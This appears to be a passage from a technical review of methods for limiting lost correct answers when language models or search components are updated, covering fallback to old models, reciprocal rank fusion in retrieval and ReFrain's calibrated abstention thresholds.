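The new model's own confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, with scores of 82% to 85% on MMLU-Pro. It was less reliable for programs, with scores from 42% to 80% on HumanEval, perhaps because a model can assign high confidence to a fluent program that fails a test.

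For longer answers, they also measured how much more probable the new model's answer was under the new model than under the old one. A large difference indicates that the update changed the model's behaviour on that question. Adding this measure to confidence improved the predictions in 11 of 15 cases on MATH and the two programming tests, but in only two of five on GSM8K. No single sign was best for every task and update, and combining several rarely did better than the best one alone.

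These scores assume that the team knows which questions the old model answered correctly. In normal use the team doesn't know this, and the score for confidence on MMLU-Pro falls to between 59% and 63%. Low confidence suggests that the new answer is wrong, but it doesn't show whether the old model would have done better.

Sheng and Lu then tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. They highlighted three cases, using the difference between the two models as the warning sign:

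| Update and test | Correct answers lost, new model only | Correct answers lost, with fallback | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 to 2.5, GSM8K | 4.2% | 3.1% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, MBPP | 10.1% | 7.0% | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, HumanEval | 25.4% | 17.9% | +1.8 points |

Only the Gemma case had a clear net gain, and its 1.8 points amount to three of HumanEval's 164 problems. The fallback recovered five lost answers and gave up two newly correct ones. In the Qwen case, confidence alone would have caught 40% of the losses, compared with 27% for the measure in the table. Sheng and Lu chose the warning signs after seeing the results, so a team that had to choose in advance might do worse.

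Sending a question back to the old model can undo a gain but cannot cause a loss, as long as that model gives the same answer as before, so a fallback can meet any limit on losses by sending back enough questions. A team could also use a labelled sample from each region to choose what share of that region's questions to send back. This would limit losses by region without retraining, although Sheng and Lu did not test it. The team would have to keep both models running and give up more gains in regions where the warning signs were poor.

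### Replacing the search component

Many question-answering systems first search a collection of documents and then give the best passages to a language model. An update can replace the search component and leave the language model unchanged. *RAGFlip* measured the effect of replacing BM25, an older keyword-matching method, with a neural search method. A search counts as successful if at least one relevant passage is among the top results.

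When the search returned only one passage, the three neural methods lost between 8.6% and 37.5% of BM25's successes, depending on the method and the collection of questions. With ten passages they lost fewer, but the losses still varied between collections. The neural method E5 lost 2.4% of BM25's successes on HotpotQA, a large set of questions about Wikipedia, and 12.4% on FiQA, a small set about finance. Across all three collections combined, it lost 3.1%. It would therefore meet a 5% limit applied to all the questions together, but not a 5% limit applied to the finance questions alone.

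Reciprocal rank fusion combines the old and new rankings by giving each passage 1/(60 + rank) points from each list and keeping the ten passages with the most points. With fusion, all three neural methods lost fewer than 5% of BM25's successes on all three collections. E5's losses on FiQA fell from 38 to 15 of BM25's 306 successes, or 4.9%, while its net gain fell only from 127 questions to 120. On Natural Questions, the third collection, its losses fell from 63 to 12, but its net gain dropped from 1,359 to 997.

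Fusion does not guarantee a limit on how many correct results are lost. A passage that BM25 ranks first but the new method doesn't list gets 1/61 points, or 0.016, while a passage that both rank tenth gets 2/70, or 0.029. The first passage can therefore drop out of the top ten even if it is the only relevant one. The result for E5 on FiQA is also too close to 5% to pass the binomial test.

Keeping all ten of BM25's passages and adding the new method's ten guarantees that no successful search is lost in any region, but the language model then has to read up to 20 passages.

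Even this would not guarantee that the final answers stay correct. *RAGFlip* gave the passages for some HotpotQA questions to a language model and compared its answers before and after the search method changed. Of the 143 searches that a method called BGE lost, only 24 turned a correct answer into a wrong one. In most of the others, the language model was already wrong with BM25's passages.

Some correct answers also became wrong when both searches succeeded. This happened on nine of 143 sampled questions. If that rate holds for all 6,341 such questions, BGE lost about 400 correct answers, far more than the 24 it lost when searches failed. The estimate is rough because the sample is small, but it suggests that a team should limit losses in the final answers as well as in the search results.

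### Limiting losses when a model learns to decline

*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* comes closest to giving a language model an explicit limit on losses. Its method, ReFrain, adds the option to decline questions about images that have no valid answer. It has three steps:

1. A simple linear model scores how answerable each question seems, using the language model's output as it begins to answer.
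2. On 2,406 labelled questions that do have answers, the program finds the highest threshold at which the number of lost correct answers stays within the limit. A 0.5% limit allows 12.
3. When a new question scores below the threshold, the program replaces the model's answer with "none of the above". It leaves all other answers as they were.

The limit is easy to apply because an answer can change in only one way, and raising the threshold can only add refusals.

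In the main test, described earlier, a language model trained to refuse declined 87% of unanswerable questions, compared with 74% for ReFrain with a 0.5% limit. But the trained model lost 140 correct answers, compared with 8 for ReFrain. It also corrected 33 errors, while ReFrain cannot correct any errors on answerable questions. In a later test on new images, with the model and threshold fixed in advance, ReFrain lost no correct answers on 912 answerable questions and declined 66% of the unanswerable ones.

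The guarantee applies only to a limit of zero, not to the 0.5% limit. The calibration questions came in 183 groups, each based on related images. A new group from the same source has at most a 1 in 184 chance of containing any lost answer. The guarantee doesn't cover images from other sources.

The method could be extended to regions by choosing a separate threshold for each. Each region would then need at least 59 calibration groups, none containing a loss, to show with 95% confidence that at most 5% of new groups will contain one. The binomial test has the same minimum, but it counts single predictions instead of groups of questions.

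### What stands in the way of regional limits

ReFrain works on an unchanged model, whereas most updates to language models can change any answer in any way. To limit how many correct answers such an update loses in each region, a team needs to know which of the old model's answers were right. Test questions come with answers, but users' questions usually don't. The mix of topics and languages in a public test may also differ greatly from the mix in any region. For a request such as drafting a letter, there may be no single right answer.

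Even for questions that have right answers, the samples are often too small. In Sheng and Lu's analysis, the old Mistral model solved only 43 of the HumanEval problems. Certifying a 5% limit requires at least 59 correct answers, even if the new model loses none of them, and dividing the problems by region would leave fewer in each.

Training is also harder to adapt to language models. The method of Cotter and colleagues replaces each loss with a smooth function of a single score, but a language model writes an answer one token at a time, and many different programs can pass the same tests. A developer could train the new model to keep the old one's correct answers probable, but this would also penalise new correct answers that differ from the old ones.

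Companies that use a closed model over the internet cannot retrain it. They usually cannot see its internal workings either, so they cannot use the warning signs that Sheng and Lu tested. They can give both versions the same labelled questions and count the correct answers the new version loses in each region. If a region exceeds its limit, they can keep sending its questions to the old version for as long as the provider offers it.
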